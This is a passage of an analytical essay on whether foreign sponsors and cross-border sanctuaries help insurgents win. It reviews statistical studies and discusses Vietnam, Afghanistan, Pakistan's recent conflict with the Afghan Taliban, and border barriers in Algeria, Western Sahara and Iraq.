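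Even so, the extra information need not mean that sponsorship causes war. The dataset has a single entry for each group and no dates, so a state may have begun its support only after the war had started. Rubin and Malone acknowledge this and use Belgin San-Akca's data to examine timing. Of 126 groups that had foreign support and fought civil wars between 1970 and 2010, 81 (64%) first received it before the fighting had passed 25 deaths. The other 45 received support later, so it cannot have caused their wars to begin. For the 81, the timing is consistent with support making them strong, but also with sponsors choosing promising groups.

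Rubin and Malone's outcome is also whether a group goes on to fight a civil war, which is some distance from victory because most groups that fight one lose or settle. Abu Nidal's Palestinian organisation never fought one, despite substantial help from Egypt, Iraq and Libya. The study is best read as evidence about which small groups become serious insurgencies. It makes a good case that a group's own organisation matters a great deal, but leaves the effect of sponsorship open.

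### Sponsors who left for reasons of their own

A sponsor's departure is much better evidence of the sponsor's effect if it had nothing to do with how the war was going. Fearon and Laitin looked for such departures in 30 randomly chosen conflicts by reading what historians and area specialists had written about each one. Eight of the conflicts were still going on. They counted the other 22 as 23 finished wars, because they treated Iraq's Shia and Kurdish risings as separate wars.

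The specialists thought that a change in foreign support had helped to end 15 of the 23 finished wars. In all eight unfinished wars, there was evidence that foreign help was keeping the fighting going. Fearon and Laitin also judged why each foreign state had acted as it did. The reasons lay outside the war in 14 of 23 cases by one tally and 16 of 23 by another, though the two tallies don't seem to cover the same set of wars.

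Rebels lost foreign help that they had or expected in seven of the finished wars, and they won none of them:

| War | What the rebels lost | Why, according to Fearon and Laitin |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 1970–71 | Syrian military support | Unclear: a power struggle in Syria, or fear of Israel |
| Laos, 1963–79 | American support | The United States was negotiating its way out of Vietnam |
| Western Sahara, 1975–89 | Algerian and Libyan support | Algeria faced unrest at home, and Libya was cutting its aid to guerrillas generally |
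| Mozambique, 1976–92 | South African support | Apartheid was ending in South Africa |
| Chad, 1965–94 | Libyan money and arms | Libya's clients had failed it, and it wanted better relations with the West |
| Southern Iraq, from 1991 | American help that they had expected | The United States wanted a stable Iraq |
| Ethiopia (Oromo), 1999–2000 | Eritrean arms | Eritrea made peace with Ethiopia |

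In five of the seven cases, the sponsor's reasons lay mostly outside the war, while the Jordan and Chad cases are mixed. Mozambique is perhaps the clearest case. Most specialists thought that Renamo had been quite successful in winning civilian support when South Africa dropped it, so South Africa was not abandoning a failing insurgency. Without its patron, Renamo accepted a settlement on poor terms and became a political party.

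This is evidence against the idea that sponsors abandon only insurgencies that would have failed anyway, but there are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

Fearon and Laitin's assistant, Jennifer Bernal, read the histories of all the finished wars, not only those in the random sample, and found that changes in foreign support had significantly influenced just 35% of the endings. The random sample seems to have overrepresented such wars by chance. Bernal also disagreed with Fearon and Laitin on three of 22 cases, including Cuba, where she thought fading American support for the Batista government had helped Fidel Castro win.

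Some of the evidence is also thin. Fearon and Laitin call the end of Eritrean aid to the Oromo rebels a surmise. A deeper problem is that historians are more likely to mention a sponsor's departure if something happened afterwards, so a sponsor might have cut its aid in the middle of a war with no visible result and no one recorded it. Burma is a partial example of a war that continued after its sponsors left. Its hill peoples had lost American and Thai support by the mid-1990s, and most of the rebel groups made deals with the government, but the war remained on the list as unfinished.

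### The end of the Cold War

The end of the Cold War looks like the best natural test. Around 1990 the superpowers cut their aid to clients in many countries at once, mostly because of politics in Moscow and Washington. The Soviet Union had given Ethiopia's military government billions of dollars' worth of arms to fight Eritrean separatists and other enemies, but Gorbachev cut that aid in 1989. The Ethiopian leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, tried to replace it by letting Ethiopian Jews emigrate to Israel in return for Israeli military assistance. This wasn't enough, and he fell in 1991. Eritrea became independent soon afterwards. Because the government was the side that lost its sponsor, the war shows that foreign help can decide an outcome, but it doesn't show that rebels need that help.

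Stathis Kalyvas and Laia Balcells found in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (2010) that the share of civil wars that rebels fought as guerrilla wars fell sharply after the Cold War ended. If the superpowers had merely funded guerrilla movements that were already strong, the end of that money should have made little difference.

Kalyvas and Balcells argue that the Cold War had also encouraged guerrilla war by spreading revolutionary beliefs and a military doctrine for rebels, both of which faded at about the same time as the aid. The superpowers also stopped supporting many governments, which would have helped some rebels and may have turned guerrilla wars into contests between equally weak armies. The fall in guerrilla war is good evidence that the international setting matters, but we can't tell from it how much of the change came from the loss of sponsors.

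### When both sides have sponsors

Both sides in a civil war often have foreign support at the same time. Han and Keskin (2025), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention*, count 187 episodes of civil war and find that foreign states intervened in 145. In 66 of these, both the government and the rebels had foreign support.

The political scientist Noel Anderson uses the term competitive intervention for wars of this kind. His *Competitive Intervention, Protracted Conflict, and the Global Prevalence of Civil War* (2019) combines a statistical test with a study of Angola. In Han and Keskin's summary of the argument, aid to both sides makes it cheaper to keep fighting and adds to the uncertainty that Sawyer and colleagues say delays settlements.

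Angola shows how outside aid to a government can hide the value of a rebel group's sponsor. In 1975 South Africa invaded in support of UNITA and its allies against the new government. The Soviet Union responded by sending the government tanks, rockets and combat aircraft, Cuba sent thousands of troops, and South Africa had to withdraw. Rubin and Malone, citing Anderson, note that when American and South African aid to UNITA later resumed, Soviet and Cuban aid to the government roughly matched it. Neither side's help could produce a quick victory, but UNITA would surely have been worse off facing Soviet weapons and Cuban soldiers with no help.

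If such matching is common, it could explain why Lawrence found no correlation between outside support and victory while other researchers found that support prolongs wars. Aid to both sides might keep a war going for years without changing who wins.

Han and Keskin's own test points the same way. They count pairs of states backing opposite sides, so a war with two sponsors on one side and three on the other has six pairs. In wars between 1975 and 2017, each extra pair was associated with about a 7% lower chance that the war would end at any given time, or about 31% lower if the two states were already rivals. This is only a correlation, since foreign states may be drawn to wars that look likely to last.

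Expected aid can matter too. Rubin and Malone cite Bolivia, where dissidents during the Cold War expected the United States to back the government against any armed revolt and turned to nonviolent methods instead. Datasets of insurgencies leave out cases like this, where people decided not to start one.

### What a convincing test would need

A test that could separate these explanations would need better records than anyone has yet compiled:

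- Yearly figures for what each group received and from whom, so that researchers can see whether the help came before or after the group grew strong.
- Small groups that never fought a civil war, with and without sponsors.
- Every change in support, including those that had no obvious effect. Fearon and Laitin name this as a gap in their own work.
- Aid to the government over the same years.
- The reason for each change. A coup in the sponsor's capital or a peace treaty between two states is useful, because neither depends much on how the rebels are doing.
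- Separate results for survival and for victory.

With such records, researchers could compare insurgents who lost a sponsor by bad luck with similar insurgents who kept theirs, but there would still be too few wars to give a reliable answer. If keeping a sponsor doubled the chance of winning from 25% to 50%, a study would need nearly 60 decided wars in which the sponsor stayed, and as many in which it left, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard. RAND's whole list has 54 decided wars, including those without sponsors.

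Researchers could look further back for more cases, but governments often hid their aid to rebels, and evidence on older wars tends to be worse. They could instead study single wars closely, choosing those in which a sponsor or a neighbour changed its policy for reasons unrelated to the rebels' strength.

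## Why were the sanctuaries around Vietnam and Afghanistan never closed?

In Vietnam, and twice in Afghanistan, a superpower fought insurgents who had a refuge across a border, and each time it withdrew with the refuge still open. American and Soviet commanders knew the refuges were important and spent years attacking them. *Out of Bounds* (Bruscino, 2006), a US Army study of Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, concludes that the Vietnamese communists could not have won without theirs. These wars are good evidence on why a strong army may fail to close a refuge, but weaker evidence on how much a refuge matters, because the insurgents had other advantages too.

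### The trail through Laos and Cambodia

An international conference in 1954 divided Vietnam into a communist North and an anti-communist South. Communists in the South, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, started an insurgency, and from June 1959 North Vietnam sent them people and weapons. The main route, the Ho Chi Minh Trail, ran through eastern Laos and Cambodia and entered South Vietnam at many points along its western border. A second route led inland from the Cambodian coast. Laos and Cambodia were officially neutral, but Laos was too weak to evict the North Vietnamese, and Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, tolerated them until a coup removed him in 1970.

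At first porters carried supplies down the Ho Chi Minh Trail on their backs or pushed them on bicycles. Trucks and eventually tanks came later. At least 12,000 North Vietnamese entered the South in 1964 and at least 52,000 in 1967, and as many as 600,000 soldiers may have gone between 1966 and 1971. The trail also had aid stations, training grounds and farms, so it served as a refuge as well as a supply route. In November 1965 a North Vietnamese division took heavy losses in the Ia Drang valley and withdrew into Cambodia. The US government refused to let American troops follow, and the division spent six months recovering.

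American aircraft began attacking the trail in Laos in December 1964. Bruscino puts the bombs dropped on Laos at more than three million tons, three times the figure for North Vietnam, though other counts are nearer two million. From 1968 the Americans also scattered electronic sensors to find trucks and people on foot. By North Vietnam's own estimates, air attacks destroyed 13.5% of the cargo it sent south in 1969, 3.4% in 1970 and about 2% in 1971. At the 1969 rate, it had to send about 116 tons to deliver 100. These figures come from one side and leave out the cost of trucks, repair crews and anti-aircraft guns. But even if the true losses in 1969 were three times as high, North Vietnam could have delivered 100 tons by sending about 168.

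Forest hid most of the road. An American who drove along more than a mile of it in 1965 thought it good enough for trucks, yet could not make it out from a slow helicopter. Thousands of labourers repaired bomb damage at night or built bypasses, which over the years turned one road into a network. Before 1968 the Viet Cong also needed few supplies from outside, because they could draw on bases and resources inside South Vietnam. Because the communists usually chose when to fight, they could stockpile supplies and wait for the bombing to ease.

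In the spring of 1970 President Nixon finally sent ground troops into Cambodia. About 50,000 Americans and 60,000 South Vietnamese took part, but they could go only about 20 miles in, and the Americans had to leave by 30 June. They captured or destroyed 1,800 tons of ammunition and more than 8,000 tons of rice. One base had over 500 buildings, a hospital and a swimming pool. Most of the headquarters for the war in the South had moved deeper into Cambodia a month earlier. The operation closed the route from the coast and set the North Vietnamese back by months, but it did not reach the trail in Laos.

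South Vietnam attacked that trail in February 1971, with American air support but no American ground troops. Its best units drove towards Tchepone, a road junction in Laos, and met at least 40,000 North Vietnamese with Soviet tanks. The South Vietnamese reached the outskirts in March, then withdrew early in something close to a rout. Communist operations in the South slowed for the rest of the year. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam launched its largest offensive so far, and two of its three main thrusts came out of Laos and Cambodia. The incursions had given South Vietnam some time, but North Vietnam was again using the sanctuaries to launch attacks.

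### Chinese and Soviet aid

The best figures on Chinese aid come from Shao and Zhang's *Reassessment of Beijing's economic and military aid to Hanoi's War, 1964–75*, which uses Chinese diplomatic records. The table gives China's deliveries to North Vietnam in four years.

| | 1964 | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 80,500 | 220,767 | 219,899 | 101,800 |
| Artillery pieces | 1,205 | 4,439 | 7,087 | 2,212 |
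| Bullets (millions) | 25 | 114 | 248 | 29 |
| Shells (millions) | 0.34 | 1.80 | 2.08 | 0.40 |

China also sent 320,000 troops to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, with up to 170,000 there at once. They manned anti-aircraft guns and repaired railways, which freed Vietnamese soldiers to go south. China's official history values its aid from the 1950s to 1975 at more than 20 billion yuan, and the total passes $20 billion including the cost of the troops.

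Soviet aid is harder to itemise. Bruscino puts it at billions of roubles, roughly half of all aid by 1968, much of it in aircraft, tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. Vietnamese records show that Chinese aid overtook Soviet aid in 1971, exceeding it by 17%.

China and the Soviet Union were rivals, and each wanted to be North Vietnam's main friend. This gave North Vietnam more freedom than most recipients of foreign help have. In 1968 it opened peace talks with the Americans against Chinese advice. China withdrew its troops by July 1970, and its deliveries of bullets fell by almost 90% in two years, though some of that drop must reflect less fighting after heavy communist losses in 1968. The North Vietnamese continued the talks, and Shao and Zhang found no evidence that Chinese aid ever changed their decisions about the war.

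### Why the United States did not invade the North

Many American commanders wanted to attack North Vietnam on the ground, which would have threatened the source of the trail. Presidents Johnson and Nixon would not risk it. China had sent a huge army into the Korean War in 1950 when American forces approached its border. In June 1964 Mao Zedong promised North Vietnamese generals that Chinese "volunteers" would cross the border if the United States attacked the North. China tested its first nuclear weapon that October, and the Soviet Union already had a large arsenal.

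The promise may have been partly bluff. In January 1965 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that his earlier remarks about sending troops had been "empty talk". Five months later he did send troops, but to defend and repair the North, not to fight in the South. American leaders could only have found out how far he would go by invading, and misjudging him could have meant war with China.

### Did foreign help decide the war?

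Jeffrey Record, who taught strategy at the US Air War College, argues that the weak seldom defeat the strong through determination and good strategy alone. "Substantial external assistance may be required to convert superior will and strategy into victory," he wrote in a passage that Shao and Zhang quote. He returned to the subject in Parameters (2006), an army journal, with Vietnam among his main examples. Reider (2014), in *External Support to Insurgencies*, goes further, holding that outside support is usually decisive and that most scholars who have compared insurgencies agree. The statistical studies are more divided than Reider suggests.

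Vietnam is an awkward example for Record's claim, because North Vietnam was fighting the war itself. It was a state with conscripts and an army of 300,000 in 1964, and its leaders saw North and South as one country. Communist forces lost about 32,000 dead in two months during the Tet Offensive of early 1968. The Viet Cong never fully recovered, and northern regular troops did most of the fighting after that. By 1975 the northern army had grown to 1.2 million, and it took the South in a conventional invasion led by tanks, two years after the American army had left. Foreign aid therefore helped one state conquer another that also had a foreign backer.

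Record could fairly reply that the North could not have sent those divisions south without Chinese railway troops and Soviet missiles. The early years also partly support him. By the beginning of 1965 South Vietnam was close to collapse, and southern guerrillas with northern supplies had done most of the damage. But after half a million Americans arrived, the Viet Cong were nearly finished as an independent force by 1970, even with foreign rifles and a refuge. The war is strong evidence that foreign aid can keep a small state fighting a superpower, but weaker evidence about what it does for guerrillas without a state.

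### Pakistan and the Soviet war, 1979–1992

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to prop up a failing communist regime, and about 115,000 were there by 1982. They fought hundreds or perhaps thousands of separate bands, known together as the mujahideen. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, doubted that the mujahideen could win. He wrote in December 1979 that, unlike North Vietnam, they had no sanctuary, organised army or central government. He urged Carter to reassure Pakistan and encourage it to help them.

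Pakistan agreed, on condition that the Americans had no direct contact with the rebels. The CIA bought weapons with American and Saudi money and shipped most of them to Karachi. Pakistan's military intelligence service took them to depots near the border and passed them to the exiled Afghan parties based in Peshawar. Private carriers then hauled them over the mountains along some 300 old caravan routes, and many of the weapons disappeared on the way. American funding rose from about $30 million in 1980 to $120 million in 1984 and $630 million in 1987. Saudi Arabia roughly matched it, and its intelligence service also paid favoured Islamist groups directly.

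The Soviet Union threatened to invade Pakistan but never did. Its aircraft and artillery hit camps across the border, its agents bribed tribesmen to commit sabotage, and its forces mined the passes. By one estimate, sealing the frontier would have taken at least 300,000 troops, more than twice the Soviet force in Afghanistan.

Soviet forces also destroyed villages, crops and irrigation in areas that fed the rebels. This made the refuge more important, because bands that could no longer get food locally had to bring it from Pakistan along with their ammunition. To reach the Panjshir valley, they had to cross at least four passes at an average of 15,000 feet, and trips to some places took a month. Groups in the far north and the central mountains received few weapons and mostly dropped out of the war, and Soviet commanders were content to leave them alone. Distance from Pakistan was probably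 one reason they dropped out, though the Hazara of the central mountains also wanted to stay out of the war and were busy fighting each other.

In 1984 the Soviet army came closer to cutting the supply routes by fighting on the Afghan side of the border. Helicopters landed commandos ahead of caravans, and large offensives cleared a stretch of the border in August 1985 and overran a major rebel base at Zhawar the following April. CIA officers in Pakistan thought the war was going badly. Then the United States supplied Stinger missiles, which one person could fire from the shoulder before taking cover. On 25 September 1986 a team near Jalalabad fired four and shot down three helicopters. Soviet pilots started flying higher, and by January 1987 a CIA officer reported that most convoys were getting through.

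How much the Stinger hastened the Soviet withdrawal is disputed. Mikhail Gorbachev called the war a "bleeding wound" in February 1986, seven months before a Stinger first hit an aircraft.

The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, but the Afghan government did not fall. Its leader, Mohammad Najibullah, still had Soviet food, fuel and weapons, and that spring his army repelled a large rebel attack on Jalalabad, a city close to the Pakistani border. Moscow and Washington then agreed to stop arming both sides from January 1992. Najibullah could no longer pay the militias that held the north for him. They changed sides, and Kabul fell in April. The refuge in Pakistan had kept the rebels in the field for more than twelve years, but they took the capital only after the government lost Soviet support.

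### The Taliban in Pakistan, 2001–2021

An American-led campaign drove the Taliban from power in late 2001, and many of their fighters escaped over the same border. Their leaders regrouped around the Pakistani city of Quetta. Allies such as the Haqqani network, a family-led armed group, settled in the tribal areas, which the Pakistani government only partly controlled. Pakistan helped to kill or capture hundreds of al-Qaeda members, but its intelligence service kept ties with the Afghan Taliban, largely to guard against Indian influence in Kabul. In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior American military officer, called the Haqqani network a "veritable arm" of that service, a charge Pakistan denied.

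American drones killed many militants in the tribal areas but did not strike Quetta. In 2016 one killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, on a road elsewhere in the same province, and the movement named a successor within days. Strikes could also weaken the Pakistani government, Washington's partner. In January 2006 one apparently killed civilians in the village of Damadola, and Pakistanis protested against their government for cooperating with the United States.

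Diplomacy failed partly because the United States needed Pakistan. Afghanistan has no coast, and many of the American army's supplies came by road from Karachi. When American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post in November 2011, Pakistan closed those roads for seven months, and the detour through Central Asia cost about $100 million more each month. Pakistan had also tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and American officials worried about who might get hold of them if the state broke down. The United States suspended most military aid to Pakistan in 2018, but the Taliban kept their refuge.

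Steve Coll, in *Directorate S* (2018), a history of the war, calls the failure to stop Pakistani interference the greatest strategic failure of the American campaign. Other analysts give more weight to causes within Afghanistan. Carter Malkasian, a historian who advised American commanders, argues that Taliban fighters were more willing to die because they could claim to be defending Islam against foreign occupation, while government soldiers served a corrupt state that depended on foreigners. The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction concluded in 2022 that the main cause of the Afghan army's collapse was the American decision to withdraw, made in the 2020 agreement with the Taliban.

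The Taliban's refuge in Pakistan does not seem to have decided the end of the war. Most of the first provincial capitals to fall in August 2021 were in the north, far from Pakistan, and many garrisons gave up with little fighting. The refuge does more to explain how the Taliban recovered after 2001 and outlasted the American reinforcements of 2010 and 2011. Without it, they might not have survived long enough to benefit when the government collapsed.

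### The price of attacking the host

| War | Refuge | What protected it | What the counterinsurgent did there | What it held back from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Laos and Cambodia, with North Vietnam behind them | Chinese and Soviet backing for the North | Bombing, raids, short invasions in 1970 and 1971 | Invading North Vietnam |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Pakistan | American backing | Air raids, shelling, sabotage | Invading Pakistan |
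| Afghanistan, 2001–21 | Pakistan | Its own nuclear weapons, and its supply roads | Drone strikes, rare raids | A ground campaign in Quetta or the tribal areas |

In each war the counterinsurgent avoided steps that might have led to war with a nuclear power or a state it needed. It went furthest in Laos and Cambodia, where the sanctuaries were least protected. But protection may not fully explain why the sanctuaries stayed open. Closing a long, mountainous frontier takes a great many soldiers whoever is on the other side, and an army that occupied the host country might have faced a second insurgency there.

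### Pakistan on the other side

Pakistan now faces insurgents with a foreign sanctuary, a problem it once caused for others. The Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement from the Afghan Taliban but an old ally of it, are fighting to overthrow the Pakistani state, and since 2021 a government friendly to them has ruled Afghanistan. According to a UN Security Council report described in Mahmood (2026), *UNSC report details Kabul-TTP nexus*, more than 7,000 of their fighters are in Afghanistan, and Kabul gives them money, supplies and military help. The group is also trying to acquire drones. Mahmood writes for a Pakistani newspaper and uses the Pakistani government's hostile name for the group. Kabul has long denied sheltering it.

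Pakistan's conflict with Afghanistan is a useful test because Afghanistan has no nuclear weapons and no ally has gone to war for it, while Pakistan has nuclear weapons and an air force that can strike almost at will. In February 2026 Pakistan's defence minister declared "open war", and its UN ambassador stood by those words in August, according to Arab News' *Taliban regime has itself become a proxy trying to destabilize the region* (2026). CBS News' *Pakistani airstrikes kill at least 13 in Afghanistan, Taliban says* reports that in June Pakistan said its air strikes had killed 26 militants, while Kabul counted at least 13 dead, 11 of them children.

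Nearly three months of relative calm followed, with China mediating. On 4 September, Rahmati (2026) reported in *Pakistan Welcomes China’s Mediation but Says More Action Needed* that Pakistan welcomed China's efforts but complained that Kabul's measures against the group had achieved little. Pakistan resumed its strikes on 21 September and hit ten places three days later. According to Shahzad (2026) in *Explainer-What has turned the Afghan Taliban and Pakistan from partners to foes?*, Pakistan said it was responding to drones launched from Afghanistan, which Kabul denied sending. On 1 October, Pakistan struck Kunar in the east and Helmand in the south.

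The strikes have not closed the refuge so far, even though the host is much easier to attack than Pakistan was. This suggests air power is poorly suited to closing sanctuaries, whether or not an outside power protects the host. The obvious alternative is to send in an army, but the Soviet and American occupations of Afghanistan give little reason to expect that to work.

Pressure on Kabul may still work, since Kabul seems to be a willing host. Yousaf (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Taliban feel weight of Pakistan's pressure*, that Kabul was likely to take steps to meet Pakistan's concerns. Mahmood's account of the 7,000 fighters appeared twelve days later.

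## Can a state cut rebels off from bases across its border?

Pakistan has also tried to keep its enemies out with a fence along the Afghan border, which it began building in March 2017. About four years later, a double chain-link fence up to four metres high, with razor wire in between, covered 85% of the border, according to Land Portal's *Pakistan-Afghanistan border fence, a step in the right direction*. The Pakistani Taliban still took part in more than 1,000 violent incidents in 2025, by the count in ACLED's *TTP's resurgence lies at heart of Afghanistan-Pakistan dispute* (2026). Pakistan shut the border crossings that October, and Dawn's *Afghan border closure brings down terrorist violence in Pakistan* (2026) reported that attacks fell by 9% in November and almost 17% in December. But ACLED recorded more attacks and clashes in 2026 than at the same point in 2025.

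France had far more success in Algeria, where an electric fence nearly stopped rebels from crossing the Tunisian border. It lost Algeria anyway.

### The Morice Line

The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt against French rule in November 1954 with about 400 weapons, mostly hunting rifles and shotguns. Tunisia and Morocco gained independence from France in March 1956, and the FLN's army set up camps and depots in both. By 1957 the army was sending more than 1,000 weapons a month into Algeria. *Border Interdiction in Counterinsurgency* (Bairstow 2006), a US Marine officer's thesis, gives the fullest account of the French response.

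The first barriers were plain barbed wire, and they failed. One night in August 1956, rebels carried off five kilometres of it and left a stake with a page from a French tactics manual, which read "any obstacle not covered by fire is ineffective".

France followed that advice when it built the Morice Line, which it named after its defence minister and completed in September 1957. The line ran south from the Mediterranean to the Sahara, mostly some way inside Algeria. Bairstow gives its length as 200 miles (320 km), while Chemins de mémoire's *1958 A new Republic at war*, a French government history, gives 450 km. An extension in 1958 probably explains much of the difference. The main obstacle was an eight-foot fence carrying 5,000 volts, with about 50 metres of minefield on each side.

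The fence was mostly a way of finding people. A crossing usually went like this:

1. A group of rebels, anything from a platoon to a battalion, cut the fence with insulated cutters or blew a hole in it.
2. Engineers at the nearest power station, one of a chain 15 to 20 km apart, detected the break and worked out where it was.
3. Artillery shelled the gap to slow the group down.
4. Mobile reserves drove to the spot. If the group was large, the army sent armoured vehicles and sometimes dropped paratroopers in its path.
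5. The rebels who had got through scattered, and patrols hunted them.

The navy also lent ship radars, which could pick up a group before it reached the wire. An account on alger-roi.fr, a website about French Algeria, describes crews sweeping the ground from dusk to dawn and rebels carrying portable radios that crackled when the beam passed over them. Many places in the mountains were out of reach of both radar and searchlights. Animals and bad weather set off false alarms, and floods washed away fences and mines.

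In 1958 and 1959 the army also moved more than 70,000 Algerians from the land behind the line to camps further inland, and its soldiers shot anyone they found in the cleared zone. The navy blockaded the coast, without which the FLN could have avoided the fence by bringing weapons in by sea. It seized ten ships carrying 1,350 tons of weapons, which it thought was as much as the rebels then had inside Algeria.

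The line cost 245 million francs, or about $50 million, only 0.55% of the army's budget. Manning it was the larger burden, requiring between 30,000 and 80,000 soldiers at a time when France had roughly 460,000 in Algeria.

### The frontier battles of 1958

From January to May 1958 the FLN tried to force its way through the line, mostly from Tunisia. Bairstow puts its losses at over 6,000 dead and 4,300 weapons in the line's first seven months. The historian Frédéric Médard, in *The military aspects of the Algerian War*, gives 4,000 men and 4,500 weapons for the battles themselves. The two differ more on French losses, which Bairstow puts at 273 dead and Médard at 1,000. In the FLN's worst defeat, near Souk-Ahras, a regiment of about 1,000 rebels had 529 killed and 100 captured.

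Chemins de mémoire reports that the flow of weapons from Tunisia fell from about 1,000 a month in May 1957 to 100 by early 1958. French commanders estimated that they stopped at least a third of crossings at the end of 1957 and 95% a year later. The 95% figure is probably too high, because commanders could count only the crossings they knew about, and one group of 300 to 400 fighters got through unnoticed. But the line did terrify the rebels, and by mid-1959 some fighters in Tunisia were asking to go to prison instead of trying to cross it.

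Bairstow thinks the FLN could have kept the engineers from knowing where its main groups were by cutting the fence in many places at once along 100 km. Instead, it began shelling the line, hoping to tie down as many French soldiers as possible. France meanwhile added a second belt of electrified wire and mines, the Challe Line.

### An army inside and an army outside

General Maurice Challe, who gave the second line its name, took command in Algeria in December 1958. His predecessors had spread most of their troops thinly to guard towns and roads. Challe kept those garrisons but gathered a large reserve and moved it across the country from west to east, attacking one rebel stronghold at a time. Small units stayed behind to live in the hills and track the survivors. Challe also tripled the number of Muslims serving with the French, to 210,000.

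By Médard's figures, the offensives killed 33,800 rebels and captured 14,100 between February 1959 and March 1960, leaving about 22,000. Those losses exceed the roughly 46,000 fighters the rebels had in 1958, so either the FLN recruited some 24,000 people inside Algeria during the offensives, or the French counted many civilians as rebels, or both. If the FLN recruited even part of that number, the fence cut the rebels off from weapons far better than from willing recruits.

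The Morice Line was only one reason the rebels inside Algeria grew weaker. French forces had grown about ninefold since 1954. A French intelligence operation also convinced rebel commanders that traitors had infiltrated their units, and the commanders killed an estimated 7,000 to 15,000 of their own people.

The FLN was nevertheless severely short of arms. In 1960 it had perhaps 28,000 men inside Algeria, many without a weapon. French intelligence calculated that arming them all would have taken 680 weapons and 22 tons of ammunition every month. The number of weapons inside Algeria fell, while about 74,000 sat in depots abroad.

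Around 30,000 trained soldiers who should have carried the weapons were also waiting in Tunisia and Morocco. A report to the French Senate in its 1961–62 session warned that the force in Tunisia now had heavy weapons and enough men for a large attack, just as France was withdrawing units from its reserve.

### Why France left anyway

France never invaded Tunisia to destroy that army, partly because of the consequences of a single bombing raid there. On 8 February 1958 French aircraft attacked Sakiet Sidi Youssef, a border village that sheltered rebels, after anti-aircraft fire from the village had hit French planes. The bombs struck a market and a school and killed about 70 people, 11 of them children by Médard's count. Tunisia took the case to the United Nations, and France had to accept British and American mediators. Félix Gaillard's government fell in April. In May, settlers and army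 officers seized power in Algiers because they feared that the next prime minister would negotiate with the FLN, and the crisis brought Charles de Gaulle back to office.

De Gaulle first tried to keep Algeria on new terms. In September 1959, with Challe's offensives succeeding, he offered its people a vote on their future. When he toured Algeria in December 1960, European settlers rioted against him. Muslim crowds waving FLN flags then filled the streets of Algiers and other cities that the army had controlled for three years. French troops and settlers fired on them, and officials counted about 120 dead. The protests made it hard to maintain that the FLN was a small group terrorising a loyal population, and within days the UN General Assembly recognised Algerians' right to self-determination.

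French voters approved self-determination in January 1961. Several generals, including Challe, attempted a coup in April to stop it, but failed. France and the FLN agreed a ceasefire in March 1962, and Algeria became independent in July.

Bairstow argues that the insurgency was "basically broken by 1960" and that de Gaulle could have made peace on good terms if the settlers had allowed any concession to Muslims. Most of the evidence on the fighting supports the first claim. The second is more doubtful, since the FLN had already refused de Gaulle's offer of an honourable ceasefire in 1958 and never accepted anything short of independence.

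The other reading is that the sanctuary worked. Médard thinks the FLN had given up on liberating Algeria by force and kept its army abroad until diplomacy succeeded. France could not destroy that army without invading Tunisia, so it had to keep soldiers in Algeria to guard against an invasion. The FLN's provisional government, formed in exile in September 1958, could also refuse French terms without much fear of arrest.

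The demonstrators inside Algeria in December 1960, though, needed no weapons from Tunisia, and France grew tired of the war in large part because of what its army was doing in Algerian villages and prisons. The foreign refuge better explains who ruled afterwards than why France left. In the summer of 1962 the rebels' frontier army, under Houari Boumédiène, marched to Algiers and overcame the guerrilla commanders who had fought inside the country. It installed Ahmed Ben Bella as leader, and Boumédiène overthrew him three years later.

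### Morocco's wall

Morocco's barrier has lasted much longer. When Spain gave up Western Sahara in 1976, Morocco and Mauritania divided it. The Polisario Front, an independence movement with bases around Tindouf in Algeria, fought both. According to a declassified CIA assessment, the Polisario had the upper hand until 1981, when Morocco built the first of its earth walls, known as berms, and the war then became static. UNMAS, the UN's mine agency, puts the wall's current length at 2,700 km and believes mines heavily contaminate the ground around it.

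The Polisario had problems besides the wall. The CIA's *The Polisario Front* (1983) attributes some of them to the movement's own tactics, since an attack on a Moroccan outpost in October 1981 greatly increased American support for Morocco. Later in the decade the movement also lost much of its Algerian and Libyan aid. But open desert suits a wall, because attackers have little cover, and behind the wall Morocco came to hold about 80% of the territory.

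The two sides stopped fighting in 1991 and started again in November 2020. The UN's first report after that, as summarised in Janes' *MINURSO confirms insurgency in Western Sahara*, listed 1,099 firing incidents and only 22 attempts to infiltrate. The wall hinders infiltration, but the rebels can still fire over it. In June 2025 four rockets landed in the city of Smara, fired from about 40 km east of the wall according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Crisis Group's *A Window for Diplomacy in Western Sahara* (2025) reports that Moroccan drones have kept such attacks to a minimum. After almost 50 years, the Polisario survives but has not won.

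### What researchers have found about forts and fences

*The Fortification Dilemma*, a study of Iraq by the political scientist Christopher Blair, argues that rebels with plenty of foreign supplies have the means to fight open battles and little need to treat civilians well. If border forts cut those supplies, the rebels need local people for food, money and shelter, so they treat civilians better and switch to ambushes and bombs. The coalition in Iraq funded 258 border forts from 2004. Using declassified records, Blair compared how violence changed in places that got forts with how it changed elsewhere, a method known as difference-in-differences. The forts weakened the rebels but also pushed them into closer ties with people in the borderlands.

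Algeria fits only half of this prediction. By 1958, attacks on French forces made up about a quarter of the rebels' actions, which matches the predicted move away from open battle. But most of their other actions were attacks on people and property, which does not suggest that they were treating people more kindly.

Forts made Afghanistan's borderlands safer between 2008 and 2014, according to Blair's *Essays on Border Security and Civil Conflict* (2023). Civilians relied more on government forces, and the government learned more about what was happening. But the forts also cut across markets that had long straddled the border. Smuggling became more profitable, officials took more bribes, and local opposition grew. *Border fortification and legibility* (2025), the published version, describes this as a trade-off between security and corruption.

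Blair's method assumes that places with and without forts would otherwise have followed the same trend. That may not be true, because governments tend to build forts where they expect trouble, and the problem is worse in comparisons between countries. Seven states had fortified borders in 1945 and more than 75 do now. Linebarger and Braithwaite (2022), in *Why Do Leaders Build Walls?*, argue that leaders often build walls for domestic political reasons, and Carter and Poast, in *Why Do States Build Walls?*, find that many are built because of economic differences between neighbours. A fenced border that is quiet may therefore have been quiet before the fence was built.

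With that caution, the studies mostly find that fences help a bit, in the right places:

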